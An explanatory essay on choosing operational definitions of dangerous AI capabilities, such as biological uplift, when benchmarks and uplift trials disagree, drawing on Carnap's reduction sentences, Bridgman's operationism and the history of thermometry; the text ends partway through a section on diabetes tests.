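# Choosing one operational definition of a dangerous AI capability when tests disagree

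## Dangerous capabilities, their tests and the ways tests disagree

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers and governments test systems for these capabilities. Most dangerous capabilities have more than one test, and the tests can disagree. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Götting and colleagues that in 2025 the leading AI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave novices in a real laboratory access to models of the same generation, chosen partly for their scores on that test. Of these novices, 5.2% completed a sequence of tasks modelled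 on building a virus, compared with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

The two results are compatible, since one test measured answers to questions and the other measured people's work at a lab bench. But anyone who has to decide whether the models of 2025 gave "bioweapons uplift" can't get the single answer they need from these tests.

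### Capabilities and scores

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a stricter definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, where a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Their definition covers a whole range of occasions, most of which never arise, so a test score is evidence from only a few of them.

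To turn a capability into a score, an evaluator must choose which questions or situations to put to the model and what counts as success in each. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. An evaluator could hand him some vases and check his verdicts. If only Yuan dynasty vases are available, his results are evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Biology tests have the same difficulty, because evaluators can seldom test the real task. Bengio and colleagues note that studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and limited by law and ethics.

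Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. A model might be unable to write working malware by itself, but inexperienced programmers might manage it with the model's help. Both count as dangerous capabilities, but they call for different tests. A benchmark, a standardised set of tasks with fixed scoring, usually tests the model alone. An uplift study compares how well people perform when they have an AI system with how well others perform using other tools, usually internet search.

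For these reasons a capability is a theoretical concept. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they infer it from indicators, which are test results taken as evidence for or against it. Psychologists call such a concept a construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a construct with a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its accuracy on those problems, 75%, is a criterion. The further a claim goes beyond that measurement, the more evidence the evaluator needs to justify it. Claiming that the system can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook requires fairly little additional evidence, while claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires much more.

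A dangerous capability is often far removed from what a test measures, and how far depends on the harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which made an early case for testing for such capabilities, lists offensive hacking and strong manipulation skills among them. Neither phrase is specific enough to test. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for these evaluations, notes that defining a dangerous capability requires a threat model, an account of who would do the harm and how. If the assumed attacker is a trained biologist rather than a novice, a test of how well beginners follow instructions is mostly irrelevant.

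Scores also depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training testers use to get a model's best performance. Harding and Sharadin treat the software around a model's core, such as hidden instructions and output filters, as background conditions of the test. An unchanged model can therefore earn two different scores. Elicitation is a problem for users too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had AI models never uploaded an image to them. Because performance varies so much with the prompt and the examples, Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. One success shows that a model can do a task under some conditions, but testers who see only failures may not have found those conditions.

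Scores reported under the same test name can cover different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, reports results on the Virology Capabilities Test without the 172 of its 279 questions that require images. Comparing that score with one from the full test would mean comparing results on 107 questions with results on 279.

Tests become less informative as models improve. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a well-known set of undergraduate-level exam questions. At scores this close to the maximum, a one-point gap may reflect a few badly worded questions. Asking whether models beat experts can stop distinguishing them well before a test is saturated. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory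 work with pathogens that could serve as weapons, the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts 13 models between 48.3% and 61%, against 31% for human experts. The scores still separate the models, even though all 13 beat the experts.

The last term, threshold, means the level of a capability at which a law or company policy requires safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to define and agree on thresholds while they design a test, and not to argue about them once results come in. A policy usually states its threshold in words, for example that a model "meaningfully helps" a novice. Somebody then has to translate those words into a pass mark, which is a particular score on a particular test, and two careful people can arrive at quite different pass marks.

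### Disagreement over ranking, size of change and thresholds

Tests of the same capability can disagree about three things: which models have more of it, how much a model has gained, and whether a model has reached the threshold. People often confuse these disagreements and can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Take ranking first, with an invented case of five models and two tests.

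| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The usual summary of how well two rankings match is Spearman's correlation. Where no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It equals 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other; a value near 0 means that knowing one order says almost nothing about the other. Here the squared differences sum to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 6(8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6. Half of that sum comes from model E alone. Of the ten possible pairs of models, the two tests put seven in the same order and three in opposite orders.

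With only five models, a correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence that the two tests are related. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 21 of those rankings would give a correlation of 0.6 or higher with test 1. Two unrelated tests would therefore correlate at least this strongly about one time in six.

Real comparisons can also mislead when they include few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares benchmarks of how safely AI agents (systems that take actions with tools) behave. On seven models, the rankings from two of the measures had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, and the apparent trade-off disappeared. The benchmarks still ranked the 18 models differently, which is unsurprising because they measure different behaviours. These benchmarks test conduct, not dangerous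 capability, but the warning about small panels applies to both. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger panel, computing Spearman's correlation between 56 benchmarks from the rankings of 53 models.

Tests can rank models in the same order and still disagree about how large a change is, because ranks leave out the size of the gaps between models. Suppose an update lifts a model from 40% to 70% on one test and from 88% to 91% on another. In percentage points, the first gain is ten times the second. But the update removed half of the earlier errors on the first test and a quarter on the second, so by that measure the first gain is only twice the second. The choice of scale therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Such disagreements can be wide in biology. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate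 on computer-based tasks as novices without them, while Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical laboratory task, with a range of uncertainty that included no gain.

Disagreement over thresholds matters most for policy, because safeguards apply only when a model crosses the threshold. It can arise even when two tests rank the models identically. Here are the same five models' results on two other invented tests, each with its own pass mark.

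| Model | Test 3 (pass mark 70) | Test 4 (pass mark 50) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 |
| B | 65 | 61 |
| C | 60 | 55 |
| D | 40 | 38 |
| E | 25 | 30 |

Tests 3 and 4 both rank the models in the order A, B, C, D, E, so Spearman's correlation is 1. But only model A passes test 3, while A, B and C all pass test 4. If a pass triggers safeguards, the choice of test determines whether B and C get them, and no study of correlations would have revealed this. An evaluator could make the tests agree by raising the pass mark on test 4 to 65, but would need some other reason for choosing that number.

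Two tests can also give the same verdicts when their correlation is lower. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 was only 0.6, but models A and B hold the top two places on both, so pass marks that let through the top two would give the same verdict on all five models. This can happen because correlation reflects the whole order, including swaps among models far from the threshold, while the verdicts depend only on which models reach it. High correlation between tests is useful evidence that they measure something in common, but it does not show that a regulator can use them interchangeably.

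### How often benchmark designers say what they measure

We should expect some disagreement between two tests if their designers meant to measure different things. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how clearly designers state what they are measuring. From 46,114 articles published at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, it selected the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models, and 29 expert reviewers examined them. The review splits each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly.

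Of the articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so roughly four benchmarks in ten had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Only 53.4% of articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what its designers intended, and the reviewers counted fairly modest arguments as evidence, such as a designer's suggestion that the test better captures what users want. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which would reveal any disagreement. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared results, so many published differences between models don't indicate whether chance could explain them.

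The choice of questions can unintentionally narrow what a test measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

There are reasons to be cautious about these percentages. A second reviewer checked 46 of the articles, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Because it covers language-model benchmarks in general, its figures may make tests of dangerous capabilities look worse or better than they are.

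When tests disagree, a regulator or developer can name one as the official measure and use only its result to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. They can also combine the test scores into a single number, called a composite index, and set a pass mark for it. Or they can keep several tests separate and adopt a decision rule in advance, for example that safeguards are required if the model passes any one of them.

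## Operational definitions and reduction sentences

An operational definition defines a concept by stating a procedure and the result that counts. For a dangerous capability, it could specify a set of questions, the prompts and tools the model may use, and a pass mark. This gives a developer something definite to check but doesn't help when a second test of the same capability gives a different answer. Physicists and philosophers worked on this problem between the 1920s and the 1960s, and much of their reasoning applies directly to AI tests.

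### One concept for each procedure

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new measures and ask what "pressure" meant beyond the gauges' range. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, he proposed in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it, a view that became known as operationism, or operationalism.

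Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a playing field with a ruler but calculate the distance to the moon from the time light takes to travel there and back. Bridgman considered these two concepts, which strictly needed two names. He let scientists keep a single name if both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he regarded this as a practical convenience, not proof that the procedures measured one thing.

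On this view, "capability by question test" and "capability by laboratory trial" are different concepts, so the biology results of 2025 don't conflict. A developer who wanted to report "no bioweapons uplift" would have to say which test the phrase refers to.

That discipline is useful because it stops people from unknowingly applying a verdict from one procedure to another. But in Bridgman's strict version, any detail of a procedure might matter, even how someone carrying a metre stick should board a moving streetcar to measure it. The 279-question and 107-question versions of the Virology Capabilities Test would then define two different concepts, and a new prompt would define another.

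Strict operationism also rules out asking whether a test is any good. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a procedure defines a concept, it measures that concept correctly by definition. A biology test with errors in its answer key would perfectly measure "capability by this test". A regulator deciding on safeguards wants to know what an attacker could do with the model, which is different from either test result.

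Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher of science, made the best-known case against operationism in 1966. He argued that it would multiply concepts without limit and make them unmanageable. Under operationism, ten biology benchmarks, each run with three prompts and two sets of tools, would give 60 concepts. Hempel also held that a concept is useful to science because of the laws in which it appears. Temperature, for example, is useful because it appears in many laws, including laws about gases. By that standard, "capability by question test" is useful if it helps predict something other than the results of question tests.

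His remaining objection is that equating a concept with a procedure leaves no way to correct the procedure. *Operationism*, a set of lecture notes on Hempel's argument, lists cases where a developing theory leads scientists to change their original procedures, or shows that those procedures were only approximately right. If the procedure were the concept, changing it would only replace one concept with another.

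An operationist can reply that Hempel assumes what needs proof. Two procedures may measure the same property, but anyone who claims this has to show at least that they agree where both apply. That requirement seems too strong only to someone who already trusts both tests. People who speak of "bioweapons uplift" as a single capability have often not shown that the tests for it agree.

In 1938 Bridgman conceded that, taken out of context, equating meanings with operations was "going too far." By the 1950s, psychologists were treating operational definitions as provisional tools. They used several for one concept and looked for agreement among the results, now called convergent validity. *Operationism again* objects that agreement means little without an idea of what connects the measurements, since a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly can both read 37. Scores on two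 AI benchmarks could likewise rise together just because newer models do better at most things.

### The problem of untested models

Suppose an evaluator accepts a single test and wants to define the capability by it. Let T mean that a model took the test, P that it passed, and C that it is capable. The obvious definition is

C ≡ (T → P),

where ≡ means "if and only if" and → means "if … then". In words, a model is capable if and only if it passes if tested.

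In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed why this fails. In standard logic, "if T then P" is false only when T is true and P is false. If nobody tested the model, T is false, so the conditional is true and the model counts as capable. Carnap's example was a wooden match he had burnt the day before. Nobody ever put it in water, so it counts as soluble under the same kind of definition.

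An evaluator could instead try C ≡ (T ∧ P), where ∧ means "and", but this counts every untested model as incapable. Carnap rejected both definitions because each classifies untested cases without any investigation. The earlier definition would require safeguards for every new model until somebody tests it, while this one would let a developer avoid safeguards by not testing. A regulator may have good reasons of caution or cost for choosing either default, but those reasons are not evidence of what untested models can do.

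Carnap's repair was the reduction sentence, which links a concept to a test result only where somebody has carried out the test:

T → (C ≡ P).

| Rule | Tested and passed | Tested and failed | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≡ (T → P) | capable | not capable | capable |
| C ≡ (T ∧ P) | capable | not capable | not capable |
| T → (C ≡ P) | capable | not capable | undetermined |

Another option is to define a capability by what a model *would* do if it tried, as Harding and Sharadin do. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, considered a similar repair, in which causal necessity connects the test to the response, but he thought this notion was too unclear to rely on. Philosophers have since studied such conditionals extensively, but an evaluator who accepts a "would" definition still needs evidence of what an untested model would do.

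Further knowledge can narrow that gap. Carnap added the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood don't dissolve, so the burnt match wasn't soluble either. An evaluator might likewise propose that a lightly modified copy of a capable model is also capable, and use this to classify untested copies. The evaluator would need to support this generalisation with evidence from tested copies, because some modifications might remove the relevant knowledge.

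Reduction sentences also make it easier to add new tests. Carnap noted that scientists who adopt a full definition too early have to withdraw it when they learn more, whereas they can add a reduction sentence and keep the old ones. If a law defines a capability as passing a particular test from 2025, legislators will have to amend the definition to adopt a better test.

Even one reduction sentence can turn out to be false if people repeat the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* shows that a single sentence of this form has factual consequences when the concept is a lasting property and the test can take place at different times, although Carnap treated it as a convention with no factual content. If a model passes on Monday, it is capable, so it must also pass on Friday. If it fails on Friday, the sentence is false. Evaluators can reduce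 this risk by specifying the elicitation and the number of runs in T, and by stating in P how to combine the results.

### Two tests of one capability

Now let test 1 be a laboratory trial, which a model passes if novices who use it do better than other novices by a chosen margin. Let test 2 be a set of questions with a pass mark. An evaluator who treats both as tests of the same capability accepts two reduction sentences:

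(1) T₁ → (C ≡ P₁)

(2) T₂ → (C ≡ P₂)

Take any model that has undergone both tests. By (1), it is capable if and only if it passed the laboratory trial. By (2), it is capable if and only if it passed the question test. So it passed the trial if and only if it passed the question test:

(3) (T₁ ∧ T₂) → (P₁ ≡ P₂)

C does not appear in sentence (3), which concerns only test results. The sentence is false if even one model passes one test and fails the other.

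Carnap's example was electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat in a wire, the movement of a magnetic needle or the amount of silver it separates from a solution. If physicists use all of these as measures of current, they commit themselves to factual claims about how needle movements are related to amounts of silver. This did not trouble Carnap. Hempel was less comfortable with it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, because sentences meant to explain a word turned out to imply a law of nature. His example was magnetism, which one can test by bringing small iron objects near a body or by moving the body through a loop of wire.

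A policy writer who puts two tests for a capability into a rule assumes that no model will pass one and fail the other. The writer can easily miss this assumption because the rule seems only to settle how a term is used. Five tests make ten pairs, and a mixed result on any pair would show that the assumption is false.

That bet depends partly on where the pass marks are set. Sentence (3) is false for the invented tests 3 and 4 in the previous section, even though both tests rank the five models in the same order. Moving a pass mark can make the sentence true for those models, but a sixth model might make it false again.

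After a mixed result, logic requires us to revise something but doesn't determine what. Carnap made the general point in 1934 that when a prediction fails, scientists can revise the hypothesis, reject the observation or even change the logic that connects them. In the biology case, someone could give up the assumption that a high question score shows capability, or the assumption that an unsuccessful trial with novices shows its absence. They could argue that the trial didn't test the models properly, since many participants never uploaded an image, or that it was too imprecise to exclude a moderate benefit. They could also follow Bridgman and split the concept in two. To choose among these options, they need evidence about how each test works, which the two results alone don't provide.

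Hempel described how agreement between tests could eventually support a full definition. Suppose researchers found an observable feature O, perhaps the score on a short third test, that matched the results of the laboratory trial and the question test whenever they ran either one. They would have some reason to accept C ≡ O, and they could then classify models that had taken neither original test. This definition would come at the end of the research, and later results could still overturn it.

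### Rule-in and rule-out tests

A reduction sentence of the form T → (C ≡ P) makes two claims about one test: passing shows that the capability is present, and failing shows that it is absent. An evaluator may have good grounds for only one of them. Carnap's weaker device, the reduction pair, allows the two claims to rest on different tests:

(4) T₁ → (P₁ → C)

(5) T₂ → (¬P₂ → ¬C)

Here ¬ means "not". Passing the laboratory trial shows that the model is capable, and failing the question test shows that it isn't. A model that has taken both tests will have one of four possible patterns of results.

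| Laboratory trial (test 1) | Question test (test 2) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Capable |
| Fail | Fail | Not capable |
| Fail | Pass | Undetermined |
| Pass | Fail | Contradiction |

In this pair, the laboratory trial is a rule-in test, because passing it shows that a model has the capability, and the question test is a rule-out test, because failing it shows that a model lacks the capability. Failing the trial and passing the question test are both inconclusive, so a model with both results may or may not have the capability.

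The pair still makes a factual claim, but a weaker one than (3). If a model passes the trial, it is capable by (4). If it also fails the question test, it is not capable by (5). Both can't be true, so

(6) (T₁ ∧ T₂) → (P₁ → P₂).

Any model that passes the trial must also pass the question test. Sentence (6) rules out only one of the two kinds of mixed result that (3) rules out.

If we count the models in the 2025 biology results as having passed the question test and failed the trial, the results refute sentences (1) and (2), but under the reduction pair they leave undetermined whether the models have the capability. If the roles were swapped, so that passing the question test ruled the capability in and failing the trial ruled it out, the same results would imply that the models both have and lack the capability. Whether two tests conflict therefore depends partly on what evaluators have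 decided that passing and failing show.

Evaluators need to justify those decisions. A rule-in test has to be at least as demanding as the harmful task in the respects that matter, so that a model without the capability couldn't pass. A set of questions is a poor rule-in test if a model could pass by recalling answers from its training data, or if the hard part of the real task is manual work. A rule-out test should require only what the harmful task requires. For example, a novice working with a virus may mainly need help with planning or with reading published protocols, in which case a model could fail a set of virology questions and still help.

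Elicitation matters most for rule-out tests, where evaluators conclude from a model's failure that it lacks the capability. Evaluators can define T₂ to require thorough elicitation, so that a hurried test doesn't count as a test. They then have to say what counts as thorough, and someone may later find a better elicitation method.

Two rule-in tests cannot contradict each other. If a model passes one and fails the other, the pass shows that the capability is present and the failure is inconclusive. Two rule-out tests cannot contradict each other either, because a failure shows that the capability is absent and a pass is inconclusive. A contradiction therefore requires one test of each type. So a policy can consistently require safeguards when a model passes any one of several rule-in tests. But treating failure on all of them as proof of safety uses the whole set as a rule-out test, and the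 reasons for trusting each pass don't support that.

### Weaker links between concepts and tests

With reduction sentences, one test result can still settle whether a model has a capability. Hempel and Carnap both later abandoned this view for most theoretical concepts. In 1954 Hempel proposed that scientists could introduce several concepts together through an "interpretative system", a consistent set of sentences that connects the concepts with observations without requiring a separate test for any of them.

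For biology, such a system might contain the model's knowledge, the clarity of its instructions, the user's skill at asking for help, and the user's success in the lab. One sentence could state that success requires the other three. A high question score and a failed trial would then suggest that the problem was the instructions or how participants used the model, and researchers could check this by training participants to use the models better. This is more informative than discarding one of the tests. But a system with enough parts can accommodate almost any result, so it should also predict results that nobody has seen yet.

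Carnap's later approach, from 1956, allowed links between theory and observation that hold only with a certain probability. *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* gives his example of a rule by which a theoretical state produces an observable event with probability 0.8. Carnap also thought that an observation counts only if nothing has disturbed it, since a magnetic storm, for example, can move a needle when no current flows.

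Some invented numbers show what happens to conflicts between tests. Suppose that capable models pass the laboratory trial with probability 0.8 and incapable ones with probability 0.1. For the question test the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. Before testing, the evaluator thinks that the model is as likely to be capable as not. If the two results are independent once we know whether the model is capable, Bayes' rule gives

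odds of C after testing = odds before × [p(r₁ | C) / p(r₁ | ¬C)] × [p(r₂ | C) / p(r₂ | ¬C)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the two results. A pass on the trial multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a failure on the question test multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. The odds after both are 8 to 7.

| Laboratory trial | Question test | Probability that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 96% |
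| Pass | Fail | 53% |
| Fail | Pass | 40% |
| Fail | Fail | 3% |

The pattern of test results that was a contradiction now gives a probability slightly above one half. Perfect rule-in and rule-out tests are extreme cases of the same scheme. Incapable models never pass a perfect rule-in test, and capable models always pass a perfect rule-out test.

Such numbers are harder to get for real tests. To estimate how often capable models pass, evaluators would need a group of models they already know to be capable from evidence other than these tests. They have no such group for the most severe harms. The calculation also fails if the tests share a weakness, because it would count the same error twice. It also doesn't determine whether 53% is enough to require safeguards. Carnap made a similar point in 1936, when he wrote that accepting or rejecting a hypothesis always involves a practical decision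 as well as the observations.

Evaluators also make a practical decision when they choose what to measure. Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact and fruitful one. People judge an explication by whether it stays close enough to the old concept, has clear rules of use, and helps with the work at hand, because it can't be true or false. One vague word can need several explications. For example, philosophers have separated "probability" into the support that evidence gives a claim, the frequency of an event, and the tendency of a set-up to produce it.

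"Bioweapons uplift" could also have more than one explication. One might be the increase in the share of novices who complete a fixed laboratory sequence within eight weeks, and another the time that a trained biologist saves on planning. The choice between them depends on the threat model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists purposes that include tracking progress, comparing systems and estimating risk, and there is no reason to expect one explication to suit them all. Choosing explications by purpose keeps the useful part of Bridgman's separation of concepts without requiring a new concept for every prompt.

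### Behaviour under a protocol or an underlying ability

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) takes an approach similar to Bridgman's, defining capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. It uses this term instead of "intelligence", which has no agreed definition and may bring in assumptions from biology. Similarly, it uses labels such as "shutdown avoidance" to name groups of outputs under a scoring rule, and makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

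*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the alternative, in which a capability is a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts success across tasks. Researchers rate how much each task demands and estimate the system's level from how its success rate changes as the demands rise. A system with more of the capability should do at least as well on any task that depends on it. Because the system's level is separate from the test's demands, two tests can give different results for the same system. For example, a question test might demand a lot of knowledge but little skill in guiding a beginner, while a laboratory trial might demand a lot of both.

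Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators who rely only on scores still need theory, because treating a score as evidence of capability requires some idea of what being capable at the task means. In their experiments, reported performance depended strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions, and they propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers would state and defend those assumptions. Their finding is also a reason to be cautious about estimates of hidden abilities, which need their own assumptions.

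A definition by protocol is useful in a rule because two laboratories can follow the same protocol and check each other's results without agreeing about what goes on inside a model. But if the rule is meant to prevent an attack that no protocol reproduces, someone has to infer from the test what would happen in the attack, and a definition that covers only behaviour in the test gives no basis for that inference. A theory of the underlying ability might provide one, but evaluators could trust it only if it predicted results that were not used in its estimates. If abilities estimated from question tests predicted the outcome of the next laboratory trial better than the raw scores did, evaluators would have a good reason to prefer the estimates.

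## How thermometry and medicine handled conflicting measures

Physicists spent more than a century choosing among thermometers that gave different readings before settling on one official scale. Doctors have several accepted tests for diabetes and rules for what to do when the results differ. Both cases show what an official measure needs in order to work.

### Thermometers that agreed at only two points

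In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked thermometers by his own standards. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, quotes him. Makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) mentions two that they tried, the melting point of butter and the temperature of a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory.

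The boiling point of water was not a reliable fixed point for thermometers at first. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, readings of it from the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Experimenters got a steadier fixed point by using the temperature of the steam at standard air pressure.

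Even with good fixed points, thermometers could disagree at temperatures between them. Here are the readings of three thermometers, each marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers put these five temperatures in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. But they give different sizes for every change, and a rule that applied above 45 degrees would cover the middle case if it were measured with mercury but not with alcohol.

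When thermometers disagreed, nobody could check them against the true temperature to find out which was right. A thermometer shows the volume of a liquid, Y, and the user infers the temperature, X, from a law X = f(Y). Finding f by experiment required measuring X independently of Y, but the only way to measure X was with a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws").

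De Luc tried to get around this problem in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. He assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it rises, so equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up exactly halfway between the two, at 40 on a scale with 80 degrees between the fixed points. According to NYU's slides on this part of the book, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, and he concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. So only people who already accepted De Luc's theory could use his test to choose a thermometer.

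### Regnault's check and Kelvin's definition

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Regnault tested thermometers without trying to settle which type gave the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he changed something that shouldn't affect their readings. He assumed only that a thing can't have two temperatures at once, so if two mercury thermometers in the same bath differ, at least one of them is wrong.

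Mercury thermometers made of different glass gave different readings. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Regnault then compared thermometers filled with air at different densities, and the largest gap he found was 0.29 degrees, at about 340 °C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

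This check could eliminate bad instruments but couldn't prove that a good one was correct. A thermometer filled with a sulphur compound drifted almost 3 degrees from the air thermometer at about 320 °C. Chang also points out that Regnault was lucky to reach a decision at all. Two types might each have been self-consistent while disagreeing with one another, or every type might have failed the check.

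William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked with Regnault in Paris and admired the air thermometer, but he wasn't satisfied with it as a definition of temperature. He wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) that its scale was only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it depended on the behaviour of one particular gas. He found an alternative in Sadi Carnot's theory that the work a perfect heat engine gets from moving a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies, whatever substance the engine uses. Thomson therefore proposed a scale on which a unit of heat falling through one degree always yields the same work.

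He soon had to revise it. Carnot had assumed that no heat is used up in an engine, and by 1851 James Joule had convinced Thomson that some of it turns into work. Thomson's definition of 1854 was

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ the heat it gives out at T₂. If it takes in 400 units and gives out 300, the two temperatures stand in the ratio 4 to 3.

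Nobody can build a perfect engine, so the definition still needed a link to real instruments. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show temperature on Thomson's scale exactly. An ideal gas wouldn't cool when forced through a narrow opening, but real gases do cool slightly. Joule and Thomson measured this cooling and used it to calculate the air thermometer's error, which was about 0.04 degrees at 40 °C and 0.41 degrees at 300 °C, according to the table in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*.

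The calculation was circular, because they had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887 by correcting in rounds. They wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³,

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, p₀ is standard pressure, T₀ is the temperature of melting ice, and φ is the gas's departure from the ideal. Finding T requires φ, and finding φ requires T. But one can put the air thermometer's reading in place of T, work out φ, correct the reading, and then use the corrected reading to work out φ again. This is safe because φ is tiny. At the melting point of ice and standard pressure it is about 0.12%, so starting with a temperature that is wrong by 1% changes φ by about 3% of itself and the final answer by less than 0.004%. In principle, one also has to show that the corrections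 keep shrinking, and that thermometers with different gases end up in the same place.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. He compares it to looking through scratched glasses and still seeing well enough to find the scratches. Epistemic iteration also explains how thermometry got beyond the range of its instruments. A mercury thermometer cannot measure temperatures at which mercury freezes, so in 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a thermocouple, which works by electricity, and got −40.5 °C. According to NYU's slides on this episode, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. Pouillet had already matched the thermocouple to an air thermometer. Any of these instruments could have been wrong,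 but they worked in different ways, so a shared error was less likely.

The official measure came last, and it only approximates Thomson's definition. Measuring temperature directly from basic physics is slow; one modern apparatus that Machin describes can take a week to measure a single temperature. In 1927 an international conference adopted a practical method based on the electrical resistance of platinum. Laboratories calibrate the platinum at fixed points whose temperatures gas thermometers have already established. Revisions in 1948, 1968 and 1990 each brought the measure closer to the temperature of Thomson's theory. At low and modest temperatures, the current version is off by at most about 0.01 °C. Users therefore have a convenient measure, and specialists know roughly how large its error is.

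### Three tests for diabetes

Diabetes is a group of disorders in which blood sugar is too high. The American Diabetes Association's standard for 2026, *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), accepts three tests to diagnose it in people without obvious symptoms.

| Test | What it measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | blood sugar after at least eight hours without calories | 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) |
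| Two-hour glucose | blood sugar two hours after a drink containing 75 g of glucose | 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) |
| HbA1c | glucose attached to haemoglobin in red blood cells, which reflects the past two to three months | 6.5% |

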